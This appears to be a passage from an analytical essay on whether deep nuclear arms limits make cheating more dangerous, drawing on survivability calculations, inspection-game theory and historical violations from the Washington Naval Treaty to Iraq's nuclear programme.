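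Averages can be misleading here because a submarine carries many missiles, and sinking it destroys them all. If the 25 missiles at sea are on one boat, the honest side keeps either all of them or none. A deep limit makes this problem worse unless the parties spread their few warheads over several boats, which is expensive.

Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes an argument from the American debate of the 1980s that surviving submarines might not be enough. If the Soviet Union destroyed the American land-based missiles, the United States would lose its only means of attacking Soviet silos. It could still use its submarines against Soviet cities, but the Soviet Union would have enough missiles left to destroy American cities in return, so a president might not dare to retaliate. This argument did not require the submarines to be vulnerable. The Congressional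 Research Service (1981) thought Soviet anti-submarine forces were so weak that submarines on station would escape largely unscathed.

In this argument, hidden missiles also serve as a reserve for threatening the victim after the attack. With 25 of the honest side's 50 missiles at sea, the violator could fire 75 of its 150 and keep 75. The victim would have about 28. Either number could destroy most of a country's large cities, so it is hard to see why the victim would be much more frightened than the attacker. The attacker would also be risking its own large cities on a guess about how another government would behave just after a nuclear attack on its territory. Even so, according to Podvig, the argument significantly affected the US decision to seek land-based missiles that could survive an attack and then strike Soviet silos.

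### Better accuracy and better sensors

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that technology has made both hardening and concealment less reliable. In their 2017 Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, they estimate that the chance of a warhead from an American submarine destroying a hardened silo rose from about 9% in 1985 to about 90% in 2017. They conclude that a plausible attack could eliminate 200 hardened silos. The formula gives a similar result, because two warheads at each silo would leave about two of the 200 intact.

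The results in the table differ greatly between these two values of p. With a ceiling of 20 and 100 hidden missiles, about 11 silos survive on average if p is 0.09 and practically none if it is 0.9. At 0.9, the attacker has much less need to cheat. Under a ceiling of 200, a rival's permitted missiles alone would leave only 20 silos, and 100 hidden ones would reduce this to 11. If a violator had 500 hidden missiles, M would fall below H at a ceiling of about 290 instead of 90. A deep limit that looked safe for silos in 1960 could therefore be unsafe today with the same inspectors and the same hidden stock.

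Lieber and Press conclude more broadly that further nuclear reductions could be destabilising. A treaty that cuts only nuclear weapons reduces the number of targets, while the conventional missiles, sensors and cyber weapons that could help destroy them keep improving. This is a weakness in a ceiling that counts only warheads, because accurate conventional missiles could serve the same purpose as hidden warheads without breaking the treaty. But much of the vulnerability they describe comes from the large forces the United States has today, and a ceiling of 200 on both sides would remove most of the attacker's warheads too. The brief is therefore better evidence against keeping small forces in silos than against equal reductions.

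They made a bolder claim about a decade earlier. A review of their work published by the scholarly forum ISSF quotes them as writing that the United States "could conceivably disarm" Russia or China with a first strike. Blair and Chen (2006) disputed that claim in *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy*.

### China as a test

China is the most useful case for testing this, because it has a much smaller force than the United States and has put many of its newer missiles in silos. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimated that China had about 600 warheads. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) found that it was still developing three new silo fields.

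Wu Riqiang, a Chinese arms control specialist, built a simplified model of a nuclear exchange and applied it to hypothetical attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010. He concluded in *Living with Uncertainty* (2020) that China's ability to retaliate "has been and remains far from assured" and that China's own standard for effective deterrence was very low. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, applied his model to China's forces in 2025 and a possible force in 2035. In the model, no silos survived an American attack in 2025. Only two or three would survive in 2035, even if China had filled its new silo fields with armed missiles by then. China was building 350 new silo launchers, so two warheads for each at p = 0.9 would leave between three and four, close to the CSIS result.

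The mobile missiles did better, but only if China had already dispersed them. Few survived an attack in peacetime, when the launchers are in known garrisons. If China's forces were on high alert in the 2030s, at most 22 launchers would be left, with fewer than 30 working warheads. CSIS also expects China's submarines to contribute little. China keeps one of its six missile submarines on patrol, and these submarines are much noisier than American or Russian ones. In a crisis they would probably have to stay in protected waters, from which their missiles could not reach most of the United States.

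These results support Erästö's view that the type and arrangement of weapons matter more than their number. Hundreds of new silos add two or three survivors, while dispersing the mobile launchers before an attack adds many more. The results do not show that the United States could safely attack, and the think tank itself judges that trying would be dangerous. Targeting each of 350 silos with two warheads would take 700, nearly half of the 1,550 that New START allowed, and the United States would want to keep about half of its deployed warheads for Russia. Conventional missiles could hit some of the targets, but they lack the range to reach silos deep inside China.

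Wu's history of China's early force also qualifies the lesson Acton drew from it. China has long relied on first-strike uncertainty, but the Soviet Union threatened it with nuclear attack in 1969, five years after its first test. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu takes this as evidence that a little uncertainty is not enough. He finds that Washington and Moscow began to believe China could retaliate only after it deployed intermediate-range missiles in the mid-1970s, and that Chinese leaders were not confident of this until the mid-1980s. So a very small force can face a dangerous period when others doubt that it would survive. A deep limit could put several countries in that position at once.

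### Tracking mobile missiles and submarines

The Chinese calculations depend heavily on whether the United States could find mobile launchers. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, thought the launchers' survival was not guaranteed against the huge American arsenal, but doubted that a proposed system of radar satellites could follow them continuously. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argued that other scholars had vastly underestimated how hard tracking is because they implicitly assumed that the missiles' owners would operate them badly.

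Recent wars provide some evidence, though it concerns conventional missiles. During its campaign against Iran in June 2025, Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 missile launchers, about a third of Iran's force, after preparing for years and smuggling attack drones into the country. CSIS treats this as a warning for nuclear forces, and the attacks did greatly reduce Iran's fire, from 150 missiles in the first two waves to only tens in the next ones. But against a nuclear force, an attack that left two-thirds of the launchers would have been a disaster for the attacker. The campaign also lasted days, and a nuclear power would not wait that long to respond.

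Forecasts for missile submarines have become more favourable since 2020. The Australian National University's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) looked 30 years ahead and reported that the submarines' advantages were likely to disappear. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects them to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined the technologies that worry people and found that only AI analysis of sounds from underwater microphones would improve detection. He expects gradual improvement and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

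Stefanick's reasons are partly physical. Submarines have become so quiet that the detection range of listening devices appears to be shrinking despite better signal processing. Nuclear submarines occasionally collide because neither crew has heard the other. American boats can also hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russia and China keep theirs closer to home, where aircraft, mines and attack submarines can protect them. New sensors are easier to install and maintain in home waters than near a distant enemy, so he expects them to help the defender first.

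Chen's *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%*, however, reported on a Chinese defence-industry study that suggested AI could soon make escape nearly impossible. The German broadcaster DW suggested in *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) that the study might be best understood as psychological warfare. Even if the 5% figure were right, a country with ten boats at sea would have a 40% chance that at least one survived, provided that their fates were independent, compared with 5% for a country with one boat at sea.

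Lieber and Press point out that the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during some periods of the Cold War, so no type of weapon is safe forever. Basing a treaty on submarines alone would therefore be risky. Still, the recent work suggests that American submarines have a good chance of surviving for decades. It is less reassuring for countries with only a few noisy submarines, and a deep limit is likely to include some of them.

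### Why missile defence brings the problem back

A missile that survives the attack still has to reach its target. Suppose the rival has a defence that can stop the first 20 warheads fired at it, and the honest side again keeps half of its missiles at sea. Under a ceiling of 200, about 125 missiles survive if the rival has no hidden missiles and 112 survive if it has 100, so more than 90 warheads get through in either case. Under a ceiling of 50, about 11 get through if the rival has no hidden missiles and about 5 if it has 100. Under a ceiling of 20, fewer than 20 missiles survive in either case, and the defence can stop them all.

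In this example, the honest side loses its deterrent at a ceiling of 20 even though its submarines work as intended. At 50, cheating matters again, because each silo that the hidden missiles destroy leaves one warhead fewer to overwhelm the defence. A defence of fixed size, like a hidden stock of fixed size, therefore becomes larger relative to the permitted force as the ceiling falls.

George Lewis's threshold of about 500 weapons for each of the largest powers comes from this kind of reasoning. As Reppy and Kelleher report his argument, if arsenals fell below the *perceived* capability of missile defences, which are improving, states would want more warheads to be sure of retaliating, and reductions would stop or reverse. Lewis thinks governments could avoid this only by limiting the spread of defences.

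A rough calculation suggests that a threshold of 500 is reasonable for a force in silos. At p = 0.9, an attacker that fired its lawful 500 warheads would leave about 50 missiles, so a defence that could stop 50 would be enough to prevent retaliation. But if half of the force were safely at sea, at least 250 would survive and the same defence would make little difference. The threshold therefore depends on how the parties base their weapons. It also depends on how well a defence would work against decoys and a determined attack, which nobody can learn from tests alone. Governments that plan for the worst will probably assume that the other side's defence works and that their own does not.

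The two dangers combine in China's case. The 30 or so warheads that might survive an American attack in the 2030s could devastate American cities, but CSIS notes that advocates of better defences want future systems to stop an attack of about that size. China has already denounced the planned American system, Golden Dome, as a bid for "absolute security". Wu also sees American missile defence as a possible source of instability between the two countries. Under a deep limit, China could not lawfully build more missiles in response.

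A treaty with very low ceilings would therefore need to limit interceptors as well as warheads, as Wiesner wanted. That would give violators something else to hide. Under a ceiling of 50, twenty secret interceptors could help a violator about as much as a large number of secret missiles, if they worked. But the limit need not cover every kind of defence. CSIS suggests short-range interceptors that can protect missile silos but not cities. These would force an attacker to use more warheads for each silo, and so raise M, while leaving their owner's cities exposed to retaliation.

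## Models of inspection: when cheating pays

The attack calculations assume that the violator has already hidden its missiles. A government would be tempted to try this when (1 − q)G is greater than qC, where q is now the chance of timely detection, G the gain from success and C the loss from exposure. If the gain is nine times the loss, inspectors need a 90% chance of timely detection to deter cheating, and if it is 99 times the loss, they need 99%.

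A deep limit can raise both G and C, but it may instead lower C, because other countries would have fewer weapons to respond with. Its effect on q is also unclear, because a violator that needs only a few weapons has less to hide, but inspectors have less lawful activity to sort through.

### How large a stock can stay hidden

Suppose inspectors have a 5% chance of finding each hidden item, independently of the others. They miss all of n items with probability 0.95^n, so their chance of finding at least one is 40% if there are 10 items and 99.4% if there are 100. One find is enough to expose the violation, so a large stock is very hard to keep secret even though inspectors will probably miss any given item.

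If the gain from cheating equals the cost of exposure, hiding up to 13 items is worth the risk to a violator. That limit rises to 27 items if the gain is three times the cost, and to 44 if it is nine times the cost. The amount a party would risk hiding grows with the gain, even if the inspectors are as good as before.

A low limit helps a violator when a decisive stock is small enough to escape detection. For missiles in silos, if each shot has a 50% chance of destroying a silo, a violator would need about 240 hidden missiles under a ceiling of 50 and about 70 under a ceiling of 20. Inspectors would have a 97% chance of finding at least one of the 70. Under a ceiling of zero, ten weapons might be enough, and the violator would have a 60% chance of keeping them all hidden. Cheating would then be worthwhile unless the harm from exposure were at least one and a half times the benefit of success.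 To detect a stock of ten as reliably as a stock of a hundred, inspectors would need a 40% chance of finding each item.

A violator would try to break the assumption of independence. If it put all 100 items in one tunnel, and inspectors had a 5% chance of finding the tunnel, q would be 5% instead of 99.4%. But a tunnel with 100 weapons needs more guards and more traffic than a tunnel with one, and a single defector could reveal everything.

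The chance of detection also grows over time. If the 5% is an annual chance of finding each item, the probability that all ten stay hidden for five years is only about 8%. The real figure is probably higher, because items that inspectors missed in the first year are likely to be the best hidden and so harder to find later.

### Why a ban can be easier to check than a ceiling

One clear photograph of a missile is enough to prove a violation of a ban, but under a ceiling of 500 missiles, inspectors have to show that the one in the photograph is the 501st. To do that, they have to account for all the others at about the same time.

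Registers give a ceiling some of the same advantage. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the 1991 START Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to exchange lists of their weapons and locations and to report movements between declared sites. A missile in the wrong place was then suspicious whatever the total. A ban on one type of weapon may also leave similar weapons in service. The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, but both countries kept longer-range ones, so negotiators had to add measures to stop either side from hiding banned missiles at bases for permitted ones.

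Closing production lines can help inspectors even more than clear rules, because cheating is easier to hide in a working plant. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, and the measurement of nuclear material is one of its main cases. Inspectors compare the amount of material they measure with the amount that should be there, and must decide how large a shortfall should set off an alarm.

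Suppose measurement errors follow a normal distribution, with a typical error (the standard deviation) equal to the material for two weapons. If the inspectors accept a false alarm in 5% of cases, they set the threshold at a little over three weapons' worth of missing material. They would almost certainly detect the theft of material for ten weapons and would have an 80% chance of detecting five, but only a 26% chance of detecting two. If a deep limit made two weapons decisive and the inspectors wanted an 80% chance of detecting them, they would have to accept a false alarm in 44% of cases. Closing the plant removes this problem because no legitimate flow of material is left to measure.

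These advantages depend on what remains lawful. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, observes that the line between testing and not testing a nuclear weapon is fairly clear, but the line is murky in biology, where treaties permit defensive work. Civilian industry can also provide cover after the military plants have closed. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the resulting dilemma for governments, which want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones.

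Closing plants also does little about warheads that already exist. A party that left ten warheads out of its first declaration does not need to produce any, although the hidden ones may deteriorate. The Congressional Research Service similarly argued in 2011 that any missiles Russia had hidden before START took effect would by then be ageing and probably short of maintenance.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that a state proficient in nuclear technology must be monitored more closely under a limit of zero than under a limit of a hundred weapons, because cheating at zero changes the balance of power more. This is compatible with the view that bans are easier to check, because that view is about the q inspectors can achieve rather than the q they need.

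Suppose that moving from a hundred weapons to zero raises the gain from hiding ten weapons from one times the cost of exposure to four times. The inspectors then need q to be 80% instead of 50%, so their chance of finding each weapon has to rise from about 7% to 15%. A ban would therefore have to make each hidden weapon more than twice as easy to find to keep cheating from becoming more tempting. That seems plausible for new production but much less so for a few old warheads in a sealed bunker.

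### Inspection as a game

The calculations so far give each item a fixed chance of discovery, but inspectors can choose when to look and violators can choose when to cheat. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed this problem as a game in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962). He assumed that an inspector could examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line or tremors that might be secret nuclear tests.

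*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) restates a model in which an inspector spreads a few inspections over a larger number of periods. The other party can count the inspections and will violate at most once. The inspector catches the violation only by inspecting in the period when it happens.

The smallest case has two periods and one inspection. Suppose the violator gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it is caught. If it could predict when the inspector would come, it would violate in the other period, so the inspector has to choose at random and does best to come in the first period with probability 1/3. A party that violates at once then succeeds two times in three, for an average gain of 1/3. If it waits, there is a one-in-three chance that the inspection has already been used and it can violate safely. Otherwise it complies and gains nothing, so its average gain is again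 1/3.

The violator also does best by being unpredictable, and violates in the first period with probability 1/3. Over both periods, it violates in five out of nine cases, and the inspector catches it in only one of the nine.

With ten periods, the average gain is 0.82 with one inspection, 0.48 with three, 0.20 with five and 0.04 with seven. A larger penalty can partly make up for few inspections. For a single inspection over n periods, von Stengel's general formula gives a gain of (n − 1)/(n + b), where b is the penalty as a multiple of the reward. Over ten periods, raising b from 1 to 10 cuts the gain from 0.82 to 0.45, slightly more than adding two inspections would.

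A deep limit could help the inspector here by reducing the number of opportunities to cheat. If it cut ten production runs to five, the violator's average gain with three inspections would fall from 0.48 to 0.15. But the game assumes that the inspector knows every occasion when a violation could happen. That assumption fits a declared factory fairly well, but not an undeclared tunnel that the inspector doesn't know about.

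In all these examples the violator expects to gain something whenever there are fewer inspections than periods. This seems discouraging, since *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that induces legal behaviour. A partial solution is inspector leadership, which Michael Maschler introduced in the 1960s. The inspector announces the random schedule in advance and commits to following it, without revealing which periods the draw will select. Von Stengel shows that the other party then behaves legally for as long as any inspections remain.

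Commitment works because, without it, an inspector who expected perfect compliance would be tempted to stop inspecting. In Dresher's game, occasional violations give the inspector a reason to continue. A committed inspector inspects anyway, and the other party gains nothing by violating while inspections remain. In the two-period case, the party cheats only if the inspector used the only inspection in the first period, so the chance of a violation falls from five in nine to one in three. The inspector never catches a violation, but catching one would mean that the treaty had partly failed. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) applies the same principle to inspections that can produce false alarms.

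Von Stengel also extended the game to a party that violates repeatedly, for example by stealing nuclear material in small amounts. The last theft may be worth the most because it completes a bomb. He found that the inspector can use the same schedule without knowing how many thefts have already succeeded, if the penalty for each theft is proportional to its reward.

That proviso matters for deep limits because the weapon that completes a decisive stock is worth far more than the ones before it, but the penalty may not rise to match. The inspector's best schedule would then depend on how much the violator had already hidden, which the inspector does not know.

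### What counts as adequate verification

The Congressional Research Service defines a militarily significant violation as one that might undermine the security of the treaty's members. During the 1970s, American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting such a violation in time to respond. They applied this test to SALT II. Reagan administration officials adopted a stricter standard, "effective verification", which also covered smaller violations that might need a political response. They thought the Soviet Union might break rules for no military gain, and that the United States would suffer politically if the Soviets seemed able to do so at will.

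The two standards turned out to be similar in practice. Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms-control advisers, told the Senate in 1988 that he had high but not perfect confidence that the United States would see some sign if the Soviet Union deployed a militarily meaningful force in violation of the INF Treaty. He attributed this confidence to the treaty's clear text as well as its inspections. Under a very low limit, the standards would differ even less, because almost any hidden weapon could be militarily significant.

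Inspectors therefore have to do more to meet a fixed standard as the limit falls. Suppose the standard is a 90% chance of detecting a decisive hidden stock. The table uses the earlier figures for silos and assumes that ten hidden weapons would be decisive when the limit is zero.

| Ceiling | Hidden weapons needed for a decisive advantage | Chance of finding each one that gives 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
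| 1,000 | about 9,000 | 0.03% |
| 200 | about 1,340 | 0.2% |
| 50 | about 240 | 1% |
| 20 | about 70 | 3% |
| 0 | 10 | 21% |

The inspection standard is not very demanding at ceilings of 20 or more, and it rises most when the ceiling drops to zero. If the honest parties had survivable forces, inspection might stay easy at every ceiling above zero. But the table is based on the poor missile accuracy of 1960. With modern missiles aimed at silos, the demands on inspectors would start to rise at much higher ceilings.

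Inspectors must also find a violation early enough for the other parties to respond. Suppose a violator needs twelve months to assemble a decisive stock and the other parties need four months to respond. Inspectors then have eight months to find it. With a 10% chance of discovery each month, they succeed 57% of the time. If the decisive stock is smaller and takes five months to assemble, they have one month and succeed 10% of the time. If it takes three months, even discovery on the first day is too late. Better inspection would not help in that case, and the other parties would need to respond faster.

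Governments also adjust their standard of verification to how much they care about cheating. The 2002 Moscow Treaty allowed the United States and Russia up to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each but had no verification provisions. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defense secretary, told senators that neither side had an interest in evading the treaty, and that the United States no longer sized its forces to match Russia's. It was easier to be indifferent to cheating under a limit of 2,200 warheads than it would be under a limit of twenty.

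### When inspection helps an attacker

Even if better inspection could make a deep limit workable, the parties often refuse to allow as much of it as they need. Coe and Vaynman explain why with a model in which one state could secretly arm and another monitors it. The first state can open itself to inspection, which makes cheating easier to catch but may also reveal where its forces are and how to attack them.

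The first part of the model resembles the condition for cheating, but covers many periods. Suppose that, compared with having no deal, keeping the deal is worth 20 to the state and completing a secret build-up would be worth 50. Each period of secret work has a 10% chance of completing the build-up, so one period of cheating brings an expected 5. If the build-up succeeds, the other states see the new weapons and the state loses the 20. It also loses the 20 if the monitor catches it first. Ignoring the cost of the work and any discount on the future, the monitor needs about a 17% chance of catching the state in each period to deter cheating. If the build-up would be worth 100, the monitor needs about 44%.

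This gives a minimum level of openness. There is also a maximum, above which the monitoring state would learn so much that it would prefer to attack or build up its own forces. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible even though both sides would benefit from one.

President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of 1955 shows how this can happen. The United States and the Soviet Union would have exchanged blueprints of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory freely. Washington did fear a surprise attack. But according to SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, the United States already had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces, and its main weakness was poor information about the targets. Open Skies would have supplied that information, which is mainly why Moscow rejected it.

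Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict in other periods. Between the world wars, Britain feared that the inspections needed for a broad arms agreement would reveal its military weaknesses, so it resisted them. The great powers were most successful at limiting large warships, which they could count through ordinary espionage. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. These cases support the argument fairly well, though SIPRI warns that both superpowers also used disputes over inspection as an excuse to avoid agreements they did not want.

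The conflict is probably worse for a small force that depends on concealment. Suppose a country has 50 missiles on mobile launchers and a rival has a 20% chance of finding each. On average, the rival would fail to find 40, and extra warheads would not help it destroy those. If inspections also taught the rival how the launchers are hidden and raised that chance to 60%, only 20 missiles would be safe. A country with 500 such missiles would still have 200 safe. So inspection can reduce both the largest hidden stock H and the decisive margin M, and a small force can tolerate less of a reduction in M.

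The parties can reduce this problem by choosing what to inspect. Counting a submarine's missiles in port, for example, need not reveal where the submarine will later hide. Coe and Vaynman think a ban on producing nuclear material would be easier to accept than a ban on turning it into weapons, because production usually takes place at a few large plants. Checking for weapons work could mean visiting many military bases. If no nuclear weapons were permitted, there would be no lawful nuclear force to expose, but inspectors might need access to almost every other military secret.

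One of their results seems to count against the claim about deep limits. They find that if inspection revealed nothing of military use, the parties could always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat. With good enough monitoring, the other side would see a build-up as soon as it began and could respond just as it would have without a treaty.

This result probably applies better to an agreement not to build new weapons than to deep cuts. A country that has dismantled most of its force cannot respond as it would have without the treaty, because it first must rebuild what it gave up. The model also assumes that monitoring produces no false alarms and that the periods are short enough for the other side to react quickly. Perfect detection would help much less if rebuilding took longer than the violator needed to use its advantage.

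### What happens after detection

Detection deters cheating only if it has bad consequences for the cheater. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this point in a RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960), which he followed with a *Foreign Affairs* article, *After Detection—What?*, in January 1961. According to Roberts, the article argued that governments had put great effort into detecting violations and far too little into deciding how to respond. A violator might expect to discourage, evade or endure the response.

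Whether cheating pays depends on both detection and the response to it. Let q be the chance that inspectors detect a violation, r the chance that others respond effectively once it is detected, G the violator's gain, and P the penalty if others respond. If they do not respond, the violator keeps its gain. Cheating then pays when (1 − qr)G is greater than qrP. Inspectors who catch every violation, but whose governments act on only 30% of them, deter no better than inspectors who catch 30% and always get a response. If r is zero, better inspection does nothing to deter cheating.

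Iklé distinguished restorative measures, which return the military balance to what it would have been without the treaty, from punitive ones, which leave the violator worse off. Restoring the balance corresponds roughly to a P of zero, so cheating pays whenever there is any chance of getting away with it. Iklé described the violator's attitude as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He thought the injured countries had to show that they would accept a heavier defence burden and the risk of a faster arms race. He doubted that world opinion would deter violations, because people forget them quickly, and he expected injured governments to put other long-term policies ahead of punishing violators.

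Many later critics shared his pessimism. According to the Congressional Research Service, many American analysts in the 1970s and 1980s thought the United States would lack either the military means or the political will to respond to Soviet violations. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) still argues that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process. Edward Ifft, in a working paper for the Deep Cuts Commission, called the response to violations "probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes", citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

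The US–Soviet treaties had no independent body to judge disputes or enforce compliance. They relied instead on consultative bodies, which UNIDIR (2019), the UN's disarmament research institute, considers to have been effective. Such bodies can settle misunderstandings and technical disputes, but they cannot punish a government that has decided to cheat.

Deep limits might strengthen countries' will to respond to cheating, because a secret arsenal would threaten many more of them if nobody else had nuclear weapons. That could ease a problem Roberts identifies in treaties with many members. Middle Eastern countries showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian countries showed little in Iraq's, because most of them did not feel directly threatened. Clearer evidence would also help, since Roberts found that many American allies did not trust Washington's accusations.

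But the other side would probably be less able to respond. Under a ceiling of 1,000, it can answer a violation by bringing stored warheads back into service, if the treaty allows it to keep any. Under a ceiling of zero, it has to start production again while the violator already has weapons, so even a restorative response might come too late. Closing production lines therefore makes secret production easier to detect but harder to answer. Keeping a few plants ready under international guard might be a reasonable compromise, provided the violator could not destroy or seize them first.

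## The record of violations under limits and bans

If deeper limits encouraged more dangerous cheating, the history of arms control should contain examples. The table compares four well-known violations. Iraq appears twice because UN inspectors had much wider powers there after it lost the Gulf War in 1991.

| Case | Limit | Size of the breach | Time before discovery | Means of discovery | Decisive advantage |
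|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian heavy cruisers, 1930s | 10,000 tons per ship | 13–17% over, on four ships | Nearly 5 years | Emergency repairs in a British dock | No |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | Zero for its class | Several battalions | About 6 years from the first tests | Intelligence on test flights | No |
| Soviet biological weapons after 1972 | Zero, no inspection | An industry with tens of thousands of workers | 7 years for the first strong sign, 17 for the scale | An anthrax leak, then a defector | None known |
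| Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 | Zero, inspection of declared sites | Secret uranium plants, no finished weapon | About 9 years | Defeat in war, then inspectors and a defector | Not yet |
| Iraq's nuclear programme after 1991 | Zero, inspection almost anywhere | Hidden documents and equipment | Up to 4 years | Inspectors and a defector | No |

The limit was zero in every case except the cruisers, but each limit covered only one kind of weapon. Other countries kept large forces of other kinds, including thousands of nuclear weapons in the three later cases. The record is therefore a better guide to how long governments can hide things than to what a hidden stock would be worth in a disarmed world.

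### Warships over the tonnage limit

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of each navy's battleships. According to Matthew Costlow of the National Institute for Public Policy, the caps were 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 300,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build, so a navy that cheated on cruisers could gain only somewhat better ships.

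Italy's *Gorizia*, which entered service in December 1931, weighed 11,712 tons, 17% over the limit. In August 1936 an explosion in a fuel tank forced her into Gibraltar for repairs. British officials examined her in dry dock there and concluded that she was too heavy, but Britain made no formal complaint.

US naval intelligence had expected this sort of thing. Mark Munson, an American naval officer, writes that it assumed every signatory would evade the treaty. It often could not work out the exact tonnage of Japanese ships, because Japan's navy ministry gave out misleading figures. Larger breaches were harder to hide. In Nuremberg testimony that the Battleship Bismarck Website reproduces, Admiral Erich Raeder agreed that any foreign expert who sighted one of Germany's new armoured ships would see that 10,000 tons had become 26,000. (That limit came from the Versailles treaty of 1919.)

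Small excesses could still add up. If Japan had built all its battleships 17% over the limit, its 300,000 tons would have become 351,000, or 70% of the American total instead of 60%. Japan's naval leaders had called 70% absolutely mandatory before they gave way in the negotiations, so they would have seen this as a real gain. But the United States gave up more relative strength by choice. Munson reports that the British, American and Japanese fleets ended up closer to a ratio of 5:4:3 than to the agreed 5:5:3, which put Japan at about 75% of American strength without any cheating.

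The extra weight did not decide anything in the war either. The *Gorizia*'s three sister ships, also overweight, sank in one battle in March 1941. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Bismarck (1939); Warship; Battleship* gives the German battleship's displacement as 41,700 tons against a nominal limit of 35,000. *Bismarck* is a doubtful case because a later agreement raised the limit to 45,000 tons before the Germans finished her. The British sank her on her first Atlantic operation anyway. According to the hobby blog Naval Gazing (2018), the treaty stopped an arms race and cut spending despite extensive Japanese cheating. That seems right for the 1920s. By 1941 Japan had left the treaty system, and open construction mattered far more than hidden tonnage. In a government document from that September, quoted by Costlow, Japanese officials argued for going to war before American naval power overtook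 Japan's.

### A banned missile that looked lawful

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The parties had three years to destroy these missiles, and inspections continued for another ten years, until 2001. Russia seems to have begun testing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, in about 2008. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty. Russia has always maintained that the missile's range is below 500 kilometres.

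Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, explained in 2018 how Russia had disguised the tests. The ban was clear, but the treaty allowed a party to test a missile over longer distances from a fixed land launcher if it meant to put the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each series looked lawful by itself, so analysts had to discover that both used the same missile.

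Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, argue that the violation showed that ten more years of inspection were too few. They may be right, but inspectors at declared missile bases would probably have learned little about a missile still in testing.

By late 2018 Russia had several battalions of the missile, which gave it another way to hit European targets that its lawful air- and sea-launched missiles could already reach. General Paul Selva, then the second-ranking US military officer, told senators in 2017 that Russia had gained no advantage in Europe from the deployment. The deployment mainly damaged the treaty, which the United States left in 2019.

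Costlow suggests that New START's caps on long-range weapons may have pushed Russia towards intermediate-range ones, much as the Washington treaty pushed navies towards cruisers. But the tests seem to have begun before the two countries signed New START in 2010, which counts against this explanation.

### Two secret programmes under a total ban

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but set up no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to make medicines and vaccines.

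In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 60 people died. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a weapons plant, but American scientists disagreed about the cause until outside researchers could work in the city after the Soviet Union collapsed. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a biological weapons programme far larger than Western governments had imagined. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the programme had continued after the Biological Weapons Convention.

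The Soviet biological weapons program was probably the largest violation in the history of arms control, yet it brought the Soviet Union no known advantage. Moscow already had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, and it could not threaten anyone with germ weapons while it denied having them. A hidden biological arsenal of that size would be much more dangerous in a world with few or no nuclear weapons to deter its use. A deep nuclear limit would therefore also make cheating on other treaties more dangerous.

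Iraq had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons and had opened its declared nuclear sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. From the early 1980s it secretly built plants to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. IAEA inspectors kept visiting the declared sites and raised no alarm. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, a study for the Stimson Center think tank, Steve Fetter (1996) blames this failure mainly on the agency's inability to detect undeclared facilities. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had to give notice, justify the request and get the country's permission. By 1996 it had made only one such request, to North Korea.

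After the war the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up the programme and let inspectors go almost anywhere. Within months the inspectors uncovered most of the enrichment effort, with help from satellite photographs and an Iraqi defector. Iraq had no finished weapon but might have built one within a few years. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and a former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that in 1990 it had begun a crash effort to make a bomb from reactor fuel that IAEA inspectors were supposed to be safeguarding.

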